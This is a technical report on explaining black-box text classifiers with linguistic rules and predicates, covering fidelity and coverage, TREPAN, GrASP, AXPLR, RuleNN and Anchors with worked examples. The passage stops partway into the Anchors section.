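# Explaining Black-Box Text Classifiers with Linguistic Rules and Predicates: Methods, Evidence and Limits

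## What a rule-based explanation of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Spam filters sort email into "spam" and "not spam", sentiment models mark a film review as positive or negative, and moderation systems flag comments as toxic. Many current classifiers are language models, which are neural networks trained first on large amounts of text to learn general patterns of language, and then on labelled examples of one task. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a classifier outputs only a label, so whatever it has learned about spam or toxicity stays implicit in its internal computations.

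A rule-based explanation tries to give the reason for a classifier's label as a readable condition, such as "if the message mentions a prize and contains a link, the classifier labels it spam". People often need such reasons for practical purposes. *Global reconstruction of language models with linguistic rules* (Binder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) describes businesses that mine online customer reviews. These businesses need to know that their sentiment models do not attach negative sentiment to particular countries, ethnicities or genders, which they cannot learn from an overall accuracy score.

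A very small text classifier can be understood by inspecting it. Suppose a filter keeps a list of 20 words with a weight for each, adds up the weights of the words present, and labels a message spam when the total passes a threshold. The list of weights is then the whole explanation. A language model, by contrast, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers, each of which mixes in numbers from the surrounding tokens, before producing a score for each label. BERT, the model that Binder and colleagues studied, has over 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and one cannot expect to find a parameter that stands for "prize" or for "pushy tone". Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models From Trained Neural Networks*, described the same problem in much smaller networks,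 whose nodes and connections rarely correspond to the vocabulary of the problem, so inspection does not show which features matter or how they interact. Researchers call a model like this a black box, a term that also covers models that outsiders cannot inspect because the owner keeps them secret.

### Predicates, rules and surrogates

A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of a text or part of it. Examples are "contains the word *prize*", "has a verb in the past tense" and "asks the reader for money". A rule joins predicates with AND, OR and NOT and attaches a label to the result. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) notes that most extraction methods use only AND. Some use an m-of-n rule, which holds when at least m out of n listed conditions are true. A 2-of-3 rule over "prize", "link" and "deadline" replaces three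 AND rules, one for each pair of words.

A local explanation covers why the classifier gave one particular message its label. A global explanation is meant to cover the classifier's behaviour over a whole range of inputs, and is usually a set of rules. Either can come from a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the classifier. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying such explanations, describes a simple way to build a surrogate with a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions that ends in labels. Each path from top to bottom amounts to a rule. For a global surrogate, one trains the neural network as usual, has it label the data, and then trains the tree on those labels instead of the true ones. For a local surrogate, one picks a single input, generates random neighbours of it, has the network label them, and fits the tree only to those neighbours.

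Since the surrogate learns from the classifier's labels, it should also reproduce the classifier's mistakes. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the classifier give the same label, whereas accuracy is the share on which a model or rule set gives the correct label. If a surrogate corrects some of the classifier's errors, its accuracy rises but its fidelity falls, so it explains the classifier less well.

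A single rule can be measured by its coverage, the share of inputs to which it applies, and its rule precision, the share of those inputs to which the classifier gives the rule's label. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) defines the coverage of a rule A → B as P(A) and its confidence as P(B | A) = P(A, B) / P(A). When B is the label that the classifier gives, confidence is the same as rule precision.

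In this report, "fidelity" without qualification means how often an explanation agrees with the classifier's labels. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) instead defines it as agreement between an explanation and the mechanisms by which the model reached its output. That is a much stronger property, and checking it requires some knowledge of those mechanisms, not just a list of the classifier's labels.

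### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 300 of 1,000 messages as spam, and we explain it with the rule "if the message mentions a prize and contains a link, then spam". The rule applies to 120 of the messages, and the classifier labels 108 of those as spam.

| | Classifier: spam | Classifier: not spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Rule does not apply | 192 | 688 | 880 |
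| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. Rule precision is 108 out of 120, or 90%. To calculate fidelity, we have to use the rule as a classifier and choose a label for the messages it does not cover. The natural choice is "not spam". The rule then agrees with the classifier on 108 + 688 = 796 of the 1,000 messages, a fidelity of 79.6%.

Always answering "not spam" would agree with the classifier on 700 of the 1,000 messages, so the rule's fidelity of 79.6% is only 9.6 points better than a rule with no content. This problem gets worse as the label gets rarer. If a harm detector flags 2% of messages, a surrogate that never flags anything has a fidelity of 98%. Gao and colleagues therefore report the majority baseline (always giving the most common label) next to their results. On their six two-label tasks it lies between 50.0% and 57.2%, low enough for a high fidelity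 score to be informative. Binder and colleagues instead use the F1 score, which combines rule precision with recall, the share of the classifier's positive labels that the rule catches. In the spam example, recall is 108 out of 300, or 36%, and F1 is about 0.51, which better reflects that the rule misses nearly two thirds of what the classifier labels spam.

None of these numbers depends on whether the messages are actually spam. The 12 messages that the rule labels spam but the classifier does not may be real spam. If so, the rule is right and the classifier is wrong, but the disagreements still lower the rule's fidelity.

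Adding rules can raise low coverage, but the number needed can grow quickly. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) reports an extreme case from Sebastian Thrun's work on a network that judged whether the tip of a robot arm was above a table. Ten rules covered 30.2% of the space within the arm's reach, and it took 10,000 to cover 84.4%. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that global rule sets tend to be either too crude to be accurate or too complicated to read.

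### Imitating a model, dissecting it, or building a readable one

The surrogate in the spam example imitates the classifier using only inputs and the labels the classifier assigns them, so it works even when the model's owner reveals nothing else. Pedreschi and colleagues note that in harder cases an analyst cannot query the model freely and must work from a fixed sample of its decisions. The surrogate succeeds if it predicts the classifier's labels. Binder and colleagues speak of "reconstructing" BERT rather than explaining it, because rules of this kind mostly show how inputs relate to outputs and cannot directly establish causes.

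A surrogate can match a classifier's labels without describing its internal computation. Suppose one spam filter reacts to the word "prize" and another to exclamation marks. If every message in the test set that has one also has the other, the two filters give identical labels and the same surrogate fits both equally well. Telling them apart requires inspecting their internals or testing them on a message that contains only one of the two cues.

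A third option is to replace the black box with a model that is readable from the start, which Guidotti and colleagues call transparent box design. If the rules themselves make the decision, there is no gap between explanation and model. The usual objection is that the model would have to be much simpler. Binder and colleagues argue that BERT would need drastic simplification before its mapping from input to output became interpretable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing networks, adds that claims that a model is "interpretable by design" also need checking, because often only part of the model is transparent. Its example is attention, the weights that set how much each token contributes at a given step. Many people took these weights as a built-in explanation, but several papers then reached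 contradictory conclusions about whether they are one. The survey also notes that critics often accuse methods that explain a finished model of producing false explanations. These methods do, however, leave the model's performance unchanged.

### Rules from units and rules from answers

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method for extracting rules from neural networks to 1988. They find many papers in the 1990s, then a decline, and a revival once interpretability became a concern again. Much of the vocabulary comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), whose *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* sorted methods partly by how much of the network's internals they use. Decompositional methods work from the network's individual units, pedagogical methods use only its inputs and outputs,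 and eclectic methods combine the two.

A single unit illustrates the decompositional idea. Suppose a hidden unit switches on when its weighted inputs add up to more than 5, and it has weights of 3, 3 and −4 on the yes-or-no inputs a, b and c. It switches on only when a and b are present and c is absent, so its rule is "a AND b AND NOT c". A method by Li-Min Fu, which Corbett-Clark describes, wrote such rules for every unit, gave each hidden unit a temporary name, and then replaced the names with the units' rules until the labels were defined in terms of the inputs alone. The method was approximate because it treated units as on-off switches, while real units switch on gradually. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, had earlier extracted rules from networks that already had expert rules built into their structure. Corbett-Clark objects that Towell and Shavlik's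 simplifications altered the network by an unmeasured amount, so the rules had no guaranteed relation to the original network.

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method, which grows a decision tree by querying the network. An ordinary tree learner has less data for deeper splits because each split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy the conditions on the path so far and has the network label them, so that every split is based on at least 1,000 cases. It first extends the branch where fidelity can improve most, which it estimates by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network still disagree.

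With at most 15 questions per tree, fidelity on unseen cases was 94.1% for heart disease records, 95.9% for votes in the US Congress, 92.4% for finding protein-coding regions in DNA and 85.7% for recognising promoters, another kind of DNA sequence. All four trees were also more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm learned from the true labels, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The promoter results show that accuracy and fidelity can differ. The tree was correct on 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network on 85.7%, while the network was correct on 90.6%. Since there are two possible labels, these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on roughly 6% of cases.

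*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the pedagogical approach to a 1994 paper by the same pair, which framed rule extraction as a learning task, and credits Andrews and colleagues with the name. Craven's thesis calls pedagogical methods "global" and unit-by-unit methods "local", but this usage is unrelated to the present distinction between explaining a whole model and explaining one prediction.

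The pedagogical route is attractive for language models because it avoids chaining rules through every layer. Binder and colleagues reject decompositional extraction for BERT because they consider such a chain as hard to follow as the network itself. More recent methods use the network's internals again, but selectively. Gao and colleagues read a small number of named internal signals and don't try to translate every unit.

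### Why text is harder than a table

TREPAN's four data sets had between 13 and 64 columns, each with a meaning. A rule about a column such as a patient's age needs no further interpretation. Text has no such columns. People find it easy to read, as Guidotti and colleagues remark, but an algorithm first has to convert it into lists of numbers, which are hard for people to read. Someone therefore has to choose the predicates before any rule can be built.

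Rules built from single words have three problems. First, most words are rare. Only 24 words met the frequency threshold that Gao and colleagues set for rules about a sarcasm classifier. Second, a word's meaning depends on its context, so "free" in "claim your free prize" is a different signal from "free" in "are you free on Friday?". Third, the same idea can be worded in many ways. "You have won", "your number came up" and "collect your reward" share no content words, so a rule based on a word from one of them misses the other two.

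In the same study, the best single word reproduced 61.4% of the classifiers' decisions on average across five two-label tasks, and 32 words together reproduced 74.6%. Sixteen signals from inside the classifiers, combined by the same fitting procedure, reproduced 91.6%. Only the source of the predicates differed, so the shortfall comes from the words and not from how the rules combined them. These words were the simplest kind of readable predicate available, so other kinds may still work. Binder and colleagues also think that rules about specific words generalise poorly, and they build theirs from grammar and word meaning instead.

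Useful test inputs are also harder to generate for a text classifier. TREPAN could create a patient record by drawing a plausible value for each column, but drawing each word of a message independently produces gibberish, and a classifier's labels for gibberish may reveal little about how it treats real mail. Altered copies of a text therefore have to remain something a person might write.

### What the evidence has to show

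A useful set of rules must match the model and help the person who reads it. Madsen and colleagues treat these as separate tests and warn of a trade-off between them, since more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less well. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), a study of language models that grade essays, found a similar pattern. Summaries of the features based on writing theory matched the models' scores only moderately. The best match in every condition came from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that nobody reads directly, and even that left between 5% and 19% of the variation in scores unreproduced. The study recommends establishing the match before interpreting anything. Even with a good match, rules can agree with a classifier's labels for reasons that are not the classifier's own.

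Only studies with readers can show whether rules help them, but researchers have often used the size of an explanation as a proxy. Craven and Shavlik counted the nodes and symbols in their trees and took a low count as a sign of comprehensibility, though they admitted that comprehensibility was hard to measure. More than two decades later, Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers still used size as a proxy, and that none of the works they reviewed included a real experiment on how long people need to understand an explanation.

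## Rules built from grammatical and semantic features of a sentence

A rule about text depends on the predicates available. Gao and colleagues found that single words make weak predicates. Software that analyses grammar and meaning can supply better ones. This section illustrates each kind with the same short sentence, "Notices may be transmitted electronically".

The sentence comes from work on legal contracts. In *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification* (2020), Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues wanted to find contract sentences about communication between the two parties. They call their rules linguistic expressions because the predicates describe grammar or meaning, not only which words are present.

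### What a predicate can test

A word predicate checks for one word, such as "transmitted", and a sequence predicate checks for several words in a row, such as "may be transmitted". Reducing words to their dictionary form lets "transmit" also match "transmits" and "transmitted", but not a synonym such as "send".

A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical category. In "Notices may be transmitted electronically", "notices" is a noun, "may" and "be" are auxiliary verbs, "transmitted" is a main verb and "electronically" is an adverb. A predicate over tags does not depend on the specific words, so "auxiliary, auxiliary, verb, adverb" matches both "may be transmitted electronically" and "may be returned immediately".

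A group of word senses is broader than a single word but narrower than a tag. WordNet, a large database of English that groups words by meaning, links each sense of a word to broader terms, called hypernyms. A predicate can then match any kind of message instead of only the word "notice". The software first has to identify which sense the writer meant, since "notice" can also mean attention, as in "it escaped our notice".

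Dependency relations link each word to the word it grammatically depends on. Here "notices" is the subject of a passive verb. In "The supplier may transmit notices electronically", it is the direct object, so a dependency predicate written for one version does not match the other.

Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, and they are the same in both versions. PropBank, the annotation scheme that Sen and colleagues use, numbers the senses of each verb and the participants in each action. A0 is usually the doer and A1 the thing acted on, while ArgM covers circumstances such as manner or time. In both sentences, "notices" is the A1 of transmit.01. The same software also reports properties of the verb such as tense, voice (active or passive) and polarity (whether the sentence negates it).

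Each predicate in the table below is true of the contract sentence. The other two columns show whether it is also true of a sentence about communication and of one that is not about communication.

| Predicate | "The supplier must send us a notice" | "Goods may be returned immediately without notice" |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "transmitted" | no | no |
| Contains "may be transmitted" | no | no |
| Auxiliary, auxiliary, verb, adverb in a row | no | yes |
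| Contains a noun for a kind of message | yes | yes |
| "Notice" is the subject of a passive verb | no | no |
| "Notice" is the thing acted on (A1) | yes | no |
| The verb is passive | no | yes |

Only the semantic role gets both sentences right, but it would also match "The supplier must keep every notice", which is about storage. A good rule therefore also needs a predicate about the verb. Sen and colleagues use dictionaries for this, which are lists of related words. One of their rules assigns the label "communication" if the verb is in a list containing "inform" and "transmit" and its A1 is in a list containing "notice".

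### GrASP: searching for patterns with gaps

An expert can write such combinations by hand, but an algorithm can also search for them. *GrASP* (Shnarch, Levy and colleagues, 2017), short for "greedy augmented sequential patterns", takes two sets of texts, one with some property and one without, and returns patterns that tell them apart.

GrASP starts by attaching attributes to every word. For "argue", these include its tag, its hypernyms (such as "express") and its presence in a list of words typical of arguments. The algorithm drops attributes that match fewer than 0.5% of the texts and ranks the rest by information gain, which measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. It keeps the best 100, skipping any that largely duplicate an attribute already chosen. It then builds longer patterns from these attributes, which are called the alphabet.

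GrASP grows a pattern in two ways. Growing right adds another word position, so [noun] becomes [noun][verb]. Growing inside adds a condition to the last position, so [noun] becomes [noun, kind of message]. After each round, GrASP keeps only the 100 most informative patterns, and patterns have a maximum length of five. On the contract sentence, the search might go from [noun] to [noun, kind of message] and then to [noun, kind of message][verb], which matches "Notices" and "transmitted" and skips the words between them.

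The original algorithm allowed gaps as long as the whole match fitted into a window of ten words. *GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) presents a public software library for the method that can limit the number of skipped words instead. With a limit of two, the pattern finds "Notices may be transmitted" but misses "Notices under this agreement may be transmitted", where five words intervene. A semantic-role predicate does not have this problem if the parser (the program that analyses the sentence) parses the longer sentence correctly. The greedy search is also a limitation, because two attributes that carry little information separately but a lot together may never enter the alphabet, and then GrASP cannot combine them.

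Shnarch and colleagues tested the patterns on sentences from 547 Wikipedia articles, looking for claims and two kinds of evidence on 58 debatable topics. Only 2.5% to 4% of the sentences were positive examples, so they measured how many of the top-ranked sentences were correct. They ranked the sentences with a logistic regression classifier, which adds up one learned weight for each pattern present. For claims, 41.7% of the top five sentences were correct on average, compared with 30.0% using only the single attributes of the alphabet and 25.5% for a convolutional neural network, a common text classifier at the time. Ignoring the order of the elements lowered the result by 7.6 points. For evidence from studies, however, the single attributes did slightly better over the top 20 sentences, at 21.1% against 20.0% for the patterns.

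The labels in these examples came from people, so the patterns do not explain a black box. However, the two sets of texts can also be chosen by a model's behaviour. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did this for an English-to-German translation system, using 13,000 sentences whose translations people had scored. They compared the best-translated quarter with the worst-translated quarter. GrASP found 60 patterns for the good translations with a precision of at least 80%, many of them typical of software instructions containing words like "click" and "select". It found only 16 patterns for the bad translations with a precision above 60%, and the team suggests that difficult inputs are more varied. The patterns suggest where the system works well, but they do not establish which feature of an instruction makes it easy to translate.

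The same library can reveal likely shortcuts in training data. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that a classifier given only the second sentence could label 67.0% of the examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran GrASP on second sentences that either followed from the first or contradicted it. Of these, 97% of the sentences that matched one pattern, a noun followed by a form of "be" and a word for being outside, followed from the first sentence. A classifier trained on SNLI could exploit this pattern, but only testing the classifier would show whether it does.

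### Readable patterns that give a misleading explanation

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, show that a logistic regression classifier built on GrASP patterns may not be self-explanatory when the patterns overlap, even though the patterns and logistic regression are each readable. In their example, four of a sentiment classifier's patterns match the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant".

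| Pattern | Words matched | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A positive word | "better" | +1.2 |
| The words "hot sausages" | "hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| The word "nothing" | "nothing" | −0.4 |
| "Nothing" followed by a positive word | "nothing better" | −0.9 |

With a constant of −0.1, the total is +0.3, which the classifier converts into a 57% probability that the review is positive. The standard explanation ranks the patterns by weight and gives "better" as the main reason. However, every text that matches "nothing followed by a positive word" also matches the two simpler patterns, so the three weights must be added together, which gives −0.1. The phrase "nothing better" therefore counts slightly against a positive label, and "hot sausages" makes the total positive. A human reader would take "nothing better" as praise, so the classifier gets the right label for a poor reason, and the standard explanation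 does not show this.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's solution, AXPLR, treats the matched patterns as arguments that support or attack one another. In its bottom-up version, general patterns support or attack the more specific pattern that contains them. "Nothing better" has a strength of 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1 for the negative label, and "hot sausages" is the main reason with 0.5. In the top-down version, the specific pattern divides its 0.9 equally between the two general ones. "Better" then has a strength of 1.2 − 0.45 = 0.75 and remains the main reason. Both versions reproduce the classifier's output exactly, so fidelity can't be used to choose between their explanations.

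The pair tested the explanations against human judgement instead. On clothing reviews, they compared each pattern's score with people's ratings of whether the pattern, or text matching it, was evidence for a positive review. The correlation was 0.50 to 0.53 for the standard explanation, 0.63 to 0.69 for the top-down version and 0.60 to 0.63 for the bottom-up version, counting only the patterns that each version connects directly to the prediction. On spam messages, the raters hardly agreed with one another, so those results are hard to use. The correlations show which explanations look sensible to people, but a sensible-looking explanation may not reflect how the classifier works. In another experiment, 100 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of one of four kinds of explanation. Their average scores were between 6.56 and 6.76 out of 10, with no significant difference between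 the kinds.

### RuleNN: a neural network made of rules

GrASP finds its patterns first, and a separate classifier then learns how to weigh them. RuleNN, which Sen and colleagues built at IBM, does both at once. It is a neural network whose trained parameters only choose predicates for rules. The rules therefore explain only RuleNN's own labels, not those of an existing spam filter or language model. RuleNN learns from labels that people supplied, not from another model's output. Sen and colleagues chose this design because they doubted that a surrogate correctly reflects how a black box reaches its predictions. RuleNN is an example of what Guidotti and colleagues call transparent box design.

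Older rule learners had trouble with this kind of data. Inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from labelled examples, traditionally looks for rules that cover every positive example and no negative ones. Such rules rarely exist for real contracts, and Metagol, a system of this type, learned no rules for any of the nine contract labels. Neural networks handle exceptions better, but they learn through small adjustments, and the choice between two predicates is all-or-nothing. RuleNN makes this choice gradual during training and then tries to recover definite rules.

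A parser first divides the sentence into actions, roughly one for each verb. RuleNN then tests every predicate on every action and records the results in a matrix M, with one row per action and one column per predicate. The full sentence in the paper continues "by registered mail", and the parser finds two actions, transmit.01 and register.02. If one predicate checks the verb against the list "inform, notify, transmit" and another checks the A1 against "notice, communication", the row for transmit.01 is (1, 1) and the row for register.02 is (0, 0).

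The separate rows matter because a rule applies only when a single action meets all its conditions. "The supplier shall transmit payment and retain all notices" contains a suitable verb and a suitable object, but they belong to different actions, so the rule does not apply. A classifier that only checked whether the features occur somewhere in the sentence would miss this difference.

Each rule has a fixed number of slots, and each slot should end up holding one predicate. During training it holds a mixture of all of them. The network keeps an adjustable number γ for each predicate in the slot and turns these numbers into weights with the softmax function:

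αᵢ = exp(γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The slot's value for an action is the sum of the weights of the predicates that are true of that action. If one predicate had a weight of 1 and the others had 0, the slot would be exactly that predicate.

RuleNN joins slots with AND by multiplying their values. This matches ordinary logic when the values are 0 or 1, since 1 × 1 = 1 and anything times 0 is 0. Other formulas also match it, such as the Łukasiewicz version, max(0, x + y − 1). But for slot values of 0.8 and 0.1, that formula gives 0 and stays at 0 after a small change to either value, so it provides no gradient for training. The product gives 0.08 and changes when either value does. Sen and colleagues chose the product because it had worked better in earlier experiments, though their design allows other formulas.

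For OR, RuleNN takes the largest value, and it treats "there is an action" in the same way, as an OR over all actions in the sentence. With k rules of m slots each, the score of a sentence is

score = max over rules j and actions a of (Mₐ · αʲ₁) × (Mₐ · αʲ₂) × … × (Mₐ · αʲₘ)

where Mₐ is the row for action a, and Mₐ · αʲᵢ is the value of slot i in rule j.

### A worked example

For example, a rule could have two slots and three predicates: the verb is in the dictionary, the object is in the dictionary, and the verb is in the future tense. Training might give the first slot the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the second slot (0.1, 0.7, 0.2).

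| Action | Predicates (verb, object, future) | First slot | Second slot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "notices may be transmitted" | (1, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| "transmit the payment" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "will transmit the payment" | (1, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| "notices will be transmitted" | (1, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The row for register.02 contains only zeros and scores 0, so the contract sentence gets the larger value, 0.72. If the sentence's true label is "communication", training will adjust the weights to raise the score toward 1, for example by moving more of the first slot's weight to the verb.

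The network's score also depends on tense, which the rule's apparent form, "verb matches AND object matches", would not lead a reader to expect. A change to the future tense raises the score from 0.72 to 1.00.

### Results on questions and contracts

Sen and colleagues gave RuleNN 50 rules with up to four predicates each and tested it on two data sets, TREC and a collection of contract sentences. TREC is public and has 5,301 training questions and 497 test questions, labeled by the type of answer required, such as a place, a person or a number. The contract data belongs to IBM and has 28,174 training sentences and 1,259 test sentences, with nine possible labels. IBM was the first party in all the training contracts, but the test contracts came from a wider range of companies, so a classifier could not do well just by learning IBM's phrasing.

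The main comparison was with a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. BiLSTMs were standard black-box text classifiers before models like BERT replaced them. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a classifier ranks every positive example above every negative one.

On TREC, RuleNN scored between 0.745 and 0.912 depending on the label, and the BiLSTM between 0.957 and 1.000. On contracts the two were close, averaging about 0.78 for RuleNN and 0.77 for the BiLSTM over the nine labels. RuleNN was better on four labels, most clearly on communication, where it scored 0.788 against 0.653. It also led on two more, but by less than the BiLSTM's results varied across network sizes. Sen and colleagues think that the BiLSTM overfitted to IBM's contracts, learning details that did not carry over to other companies.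 The BiLSTM had more than 400,000 parameters. By the paper's formula, RuleNN needs 39 × 4 × 50 = 7,800 for communication, which has 39 predicates.

The comparison slightly favored RuleNN, which also received dictionaries that people had compiled for the contract labels, while the BiLSTM received only the words. The dictionaries can't fully explain the difference, since another neural network, MINet, received the same predicates and scored only 0.580 on communication. NeuralLP, the method most similar to RuleNN, is a rule-learning network designed to fill gaps in databases of facts. It averaged about 0.53 on contracts and 0.50 on TREC, well below RuleNN.

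Many of the rules make sense to a reader. One assigns the label "term and termination" when the verb is "terminate", "expire" or "cease" and has simple aspect (neither continuous nor perfect). BoostSRL, a competing rule learner, produced a rule that assigned "communication" to any imperative verb with the tense "present participle". That rule is just as easy to read, but Sen and colleagues point out that such an action could equally belong under another label.

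### From weights to crisp rules

Rules with weights are hard to read, so Sen and colleagues convert them into crisp rules, in which a predicate is either present or absent. For each of the 50 learned rules, their procedure checks the possible combinations of predicates and keeps a combination if the product of its weights is not zero and at least one training example satisfies it.

Taken literally, the first test excludes nothing, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. In the worked example, each of the two slots can hold any of three predicates, which gives nine products. Merging those that contain the same predicates leaves six crisp rules.

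| Crisp rule | Combined weight |
|---|---|
| Verb matches AND object matches | 0.57 |
| Verb matches AND future tense | 0.17 |
| Object matches AND future tense | 0.09 |
| Verb matches | 0.08 |
| Object matches | 0.07 |
| Future tense | 0.02 |

The rules with one predicate arise when the same predicate fills both slots. The network's score for an action is the sum of the weights of all the crisp rules the action satisfies. "Notices may be transmitted" satisfies "verb matches AND object matches", "verb matches" and "object matches", whose weights of 0.57, 0.08 and 0.07 add up to the 0.72 calculated earlier. Without the weights, all six rules count equally. Joined with OR, they would assign "communication" to every sentence with a future-tense verb, including those where nothing else matches, which the network scores at only 0.02.

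The actual procedure must have been stricter than this, because it returned 188 rules for communication, while 39 predicates can form 82,251 different sets of four. Requiring that a training example satisfy the rule would remove some of these sets. The computer may also have rounded tiny weights to zero, or the team may have used a threshold, though the paper does not mention one. The 188 crisp rules also outnumber the 50 rules that the network had learned, so some of the learned rules must have produced several crisp ones.

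IBM's *Producing explainable rules via deep learning*, a patent on the method, describes a simpler conversion that takes the predicate with the highest weight in each slot. In the worked example, this gives "verb matches AND object matches". If the network assigns the label at scores above 0.5, this rule agrees with it on all eight possible combinations of the three predicates. The conversion works less well when the weights are more even. With weights of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in both slots, it gives just "verb matches". This rule accepts an action where only the verb matches, which the network scores at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but rejects one without a matching verb that has a matching object and future tense, which the network scores at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

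How often the 188 rules and the network give the same label therefore matters, but Sen and colleagues don't report it. Their main results don't show it either, because they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which requires a ranking of sentences, and crisp rules only give a yes or a no.

A companion paper, *HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019), offers some indirect evidence. It describes a tool with which experts can inspect and edit the same 188 rules. With their weights, the rules had an F1 score of 0.67 on the test contracts. The best crisp rules, their number chosen to suit the training data, scored 0.41, slightly below the 0.44 of a neural network comparable to the BiLSTM. The two versions must have labelled some test sentences differently to get different scores, but F1 measures accuracy against the true labels, so it cannot show how many. Part of the drop may also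 come from leaving rules out rather than from removing the weights. Still, one should not quote the weighted version's higher accuracy as evidence for the crisp version, which is the readable one.

Later work has tried to make the weights easier to interpret. In *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that weights of the earlier kind may leave most predicates above zero, which makes the rule hard to interpret. They let each weight vary independently as long as it isn't negative, so weights can reach zero. They also replace the product, because four conditions that are each 0.9 true multiply to 0.66, and a long rule can therefore look doubtful even when every part of it nearly holds. Their version of AND is constrained to keep the result at or above a chosen level, such as 0.9, whenever all the inputs are.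 They tested it on grid puzzles and on filling gaps in databases, not on classifying sentences. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes further by making the weights "crystallize" into a logical formula. The final network is itself the crisp rule, so there is no separate conversion to check.

### Errors from the parser and the dictionaries

A rule about semantic roles depends on a parser's output, which can be wrong, as the contract sentence shows. The paper lists "registered mail" as the A0 of transmit.01, which would make the mail the sender. In a passive sentence, "by" often introduces the doer, as in "transmitted by the supplier", but here it introduces the means. The parser also treats "registered" as a separate action, although it only describes the mail. Neither mistake affects the rule about notices, which uses the verb and its A1, but a rule that depended on who sent the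 notice would fail.

Some of the learned rules seem to depend on such mistakes. One assigns "communication" when the verb is in the future tense and its A0 contains "notice" or "communication". Its example begins "Notices required in writing under this agreement will be made". Someone else makes the notices, so a correct analysis would label them A1, and the rule would no longer apply. The rule may still help RuleNN classify contracts as long as the parser keeps making the same mistake. But a lawyer who reads "the doer is a notice" will get a wrong idea of what the rule detects, and a better parser could make the classifier worse. Sen and colleagues say correcting the parser's errors is outside the scope of their work.

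A different weakness of the dictionaries is that they can omit relevant words. If nobody has put "apprise" on the list of communication verbs, no rule that uses the list will recognise "The supplier shall apprise the buyer of any delay", however well the network has learned. The lists also make it harder to judge the rules. Sen and colleagues point out that the terms in their communication rules are all specific to communication, but people had compiled the lists for this label, which accounts for much of that specificity. The two papers also report different numbers of communication predicates, with 39 in the 2020 paper and 183 in the one by Yang and colleagues.

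For TREC, Sen and colleagues built the dictionaries automatically from words that separated the labels well in the training questions. This saves the manual work, but a word can enter a dictionary because it happened to occur with a label in that data. The resulting rule would then contain a shortcut under the name of a meaningful category.

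## Rules that explain a single prediction

RuleNN can explain only its own labels. Someone who wants to know why an existing sentiment model labelled one review positive needs a local explanation of that model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced Anchors, the best-known method that gives such an explanation as a rule. Anchors needs only the model's labels. It looks for a few words in the text that are enough to keep the label the same, so changes to the other words should almost never change it. For the review "This movie is not bad", it might return "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', then positive".

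### How Anchors searches for a rule

Each word in the text supplies a predicate, such as "contains 'bad'", and a candidate rule joins some of these predicates with AND. A 100-word review has about 10³⁰ candidate rules, too many to test one by one.

To test a candidate, Anchors creates perturbations that keep the candidate's words and replace some of the others. In the 2018 paper, each replacement is a random word with the same part of speech, and words with a similar meaning are more likely. With "not" and "bad" fixed, the perturbations might include "This film was not bad" and "That novel is not bad". The classifier labels them all, and the share that keep the original label is an estimate of

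prec(A) = E[ 1{f(z) = f(x)} ], where z follows D(z | A)

Here x is the original text, f(x) is its label, and D(z | A) is the distribution of perturbations z that contain all the words in rule A. The term 1{…} equals 1 if z gets the same label as x and 0 if it doesn't. This is rule precision as in the spam example, but measured on perturbations of one text instead of a collection of real messages.

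A rule qualifies if its precision reaches a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Because they estimate precision from a sample, they require only that P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05. Among the qualifying rules, Anchors searches for the one with the largest coverage, which here means the share of perturbations that satisfy the rule when no words are held fixed.

A toy classifier shows how the two quantities interact. Suppose it labels a text positive only if the text contains both "not" and "bad", and suppose a coin flip decides whether each word outside the rule stays or disappears. For "This movie is not bad", the exact values are:

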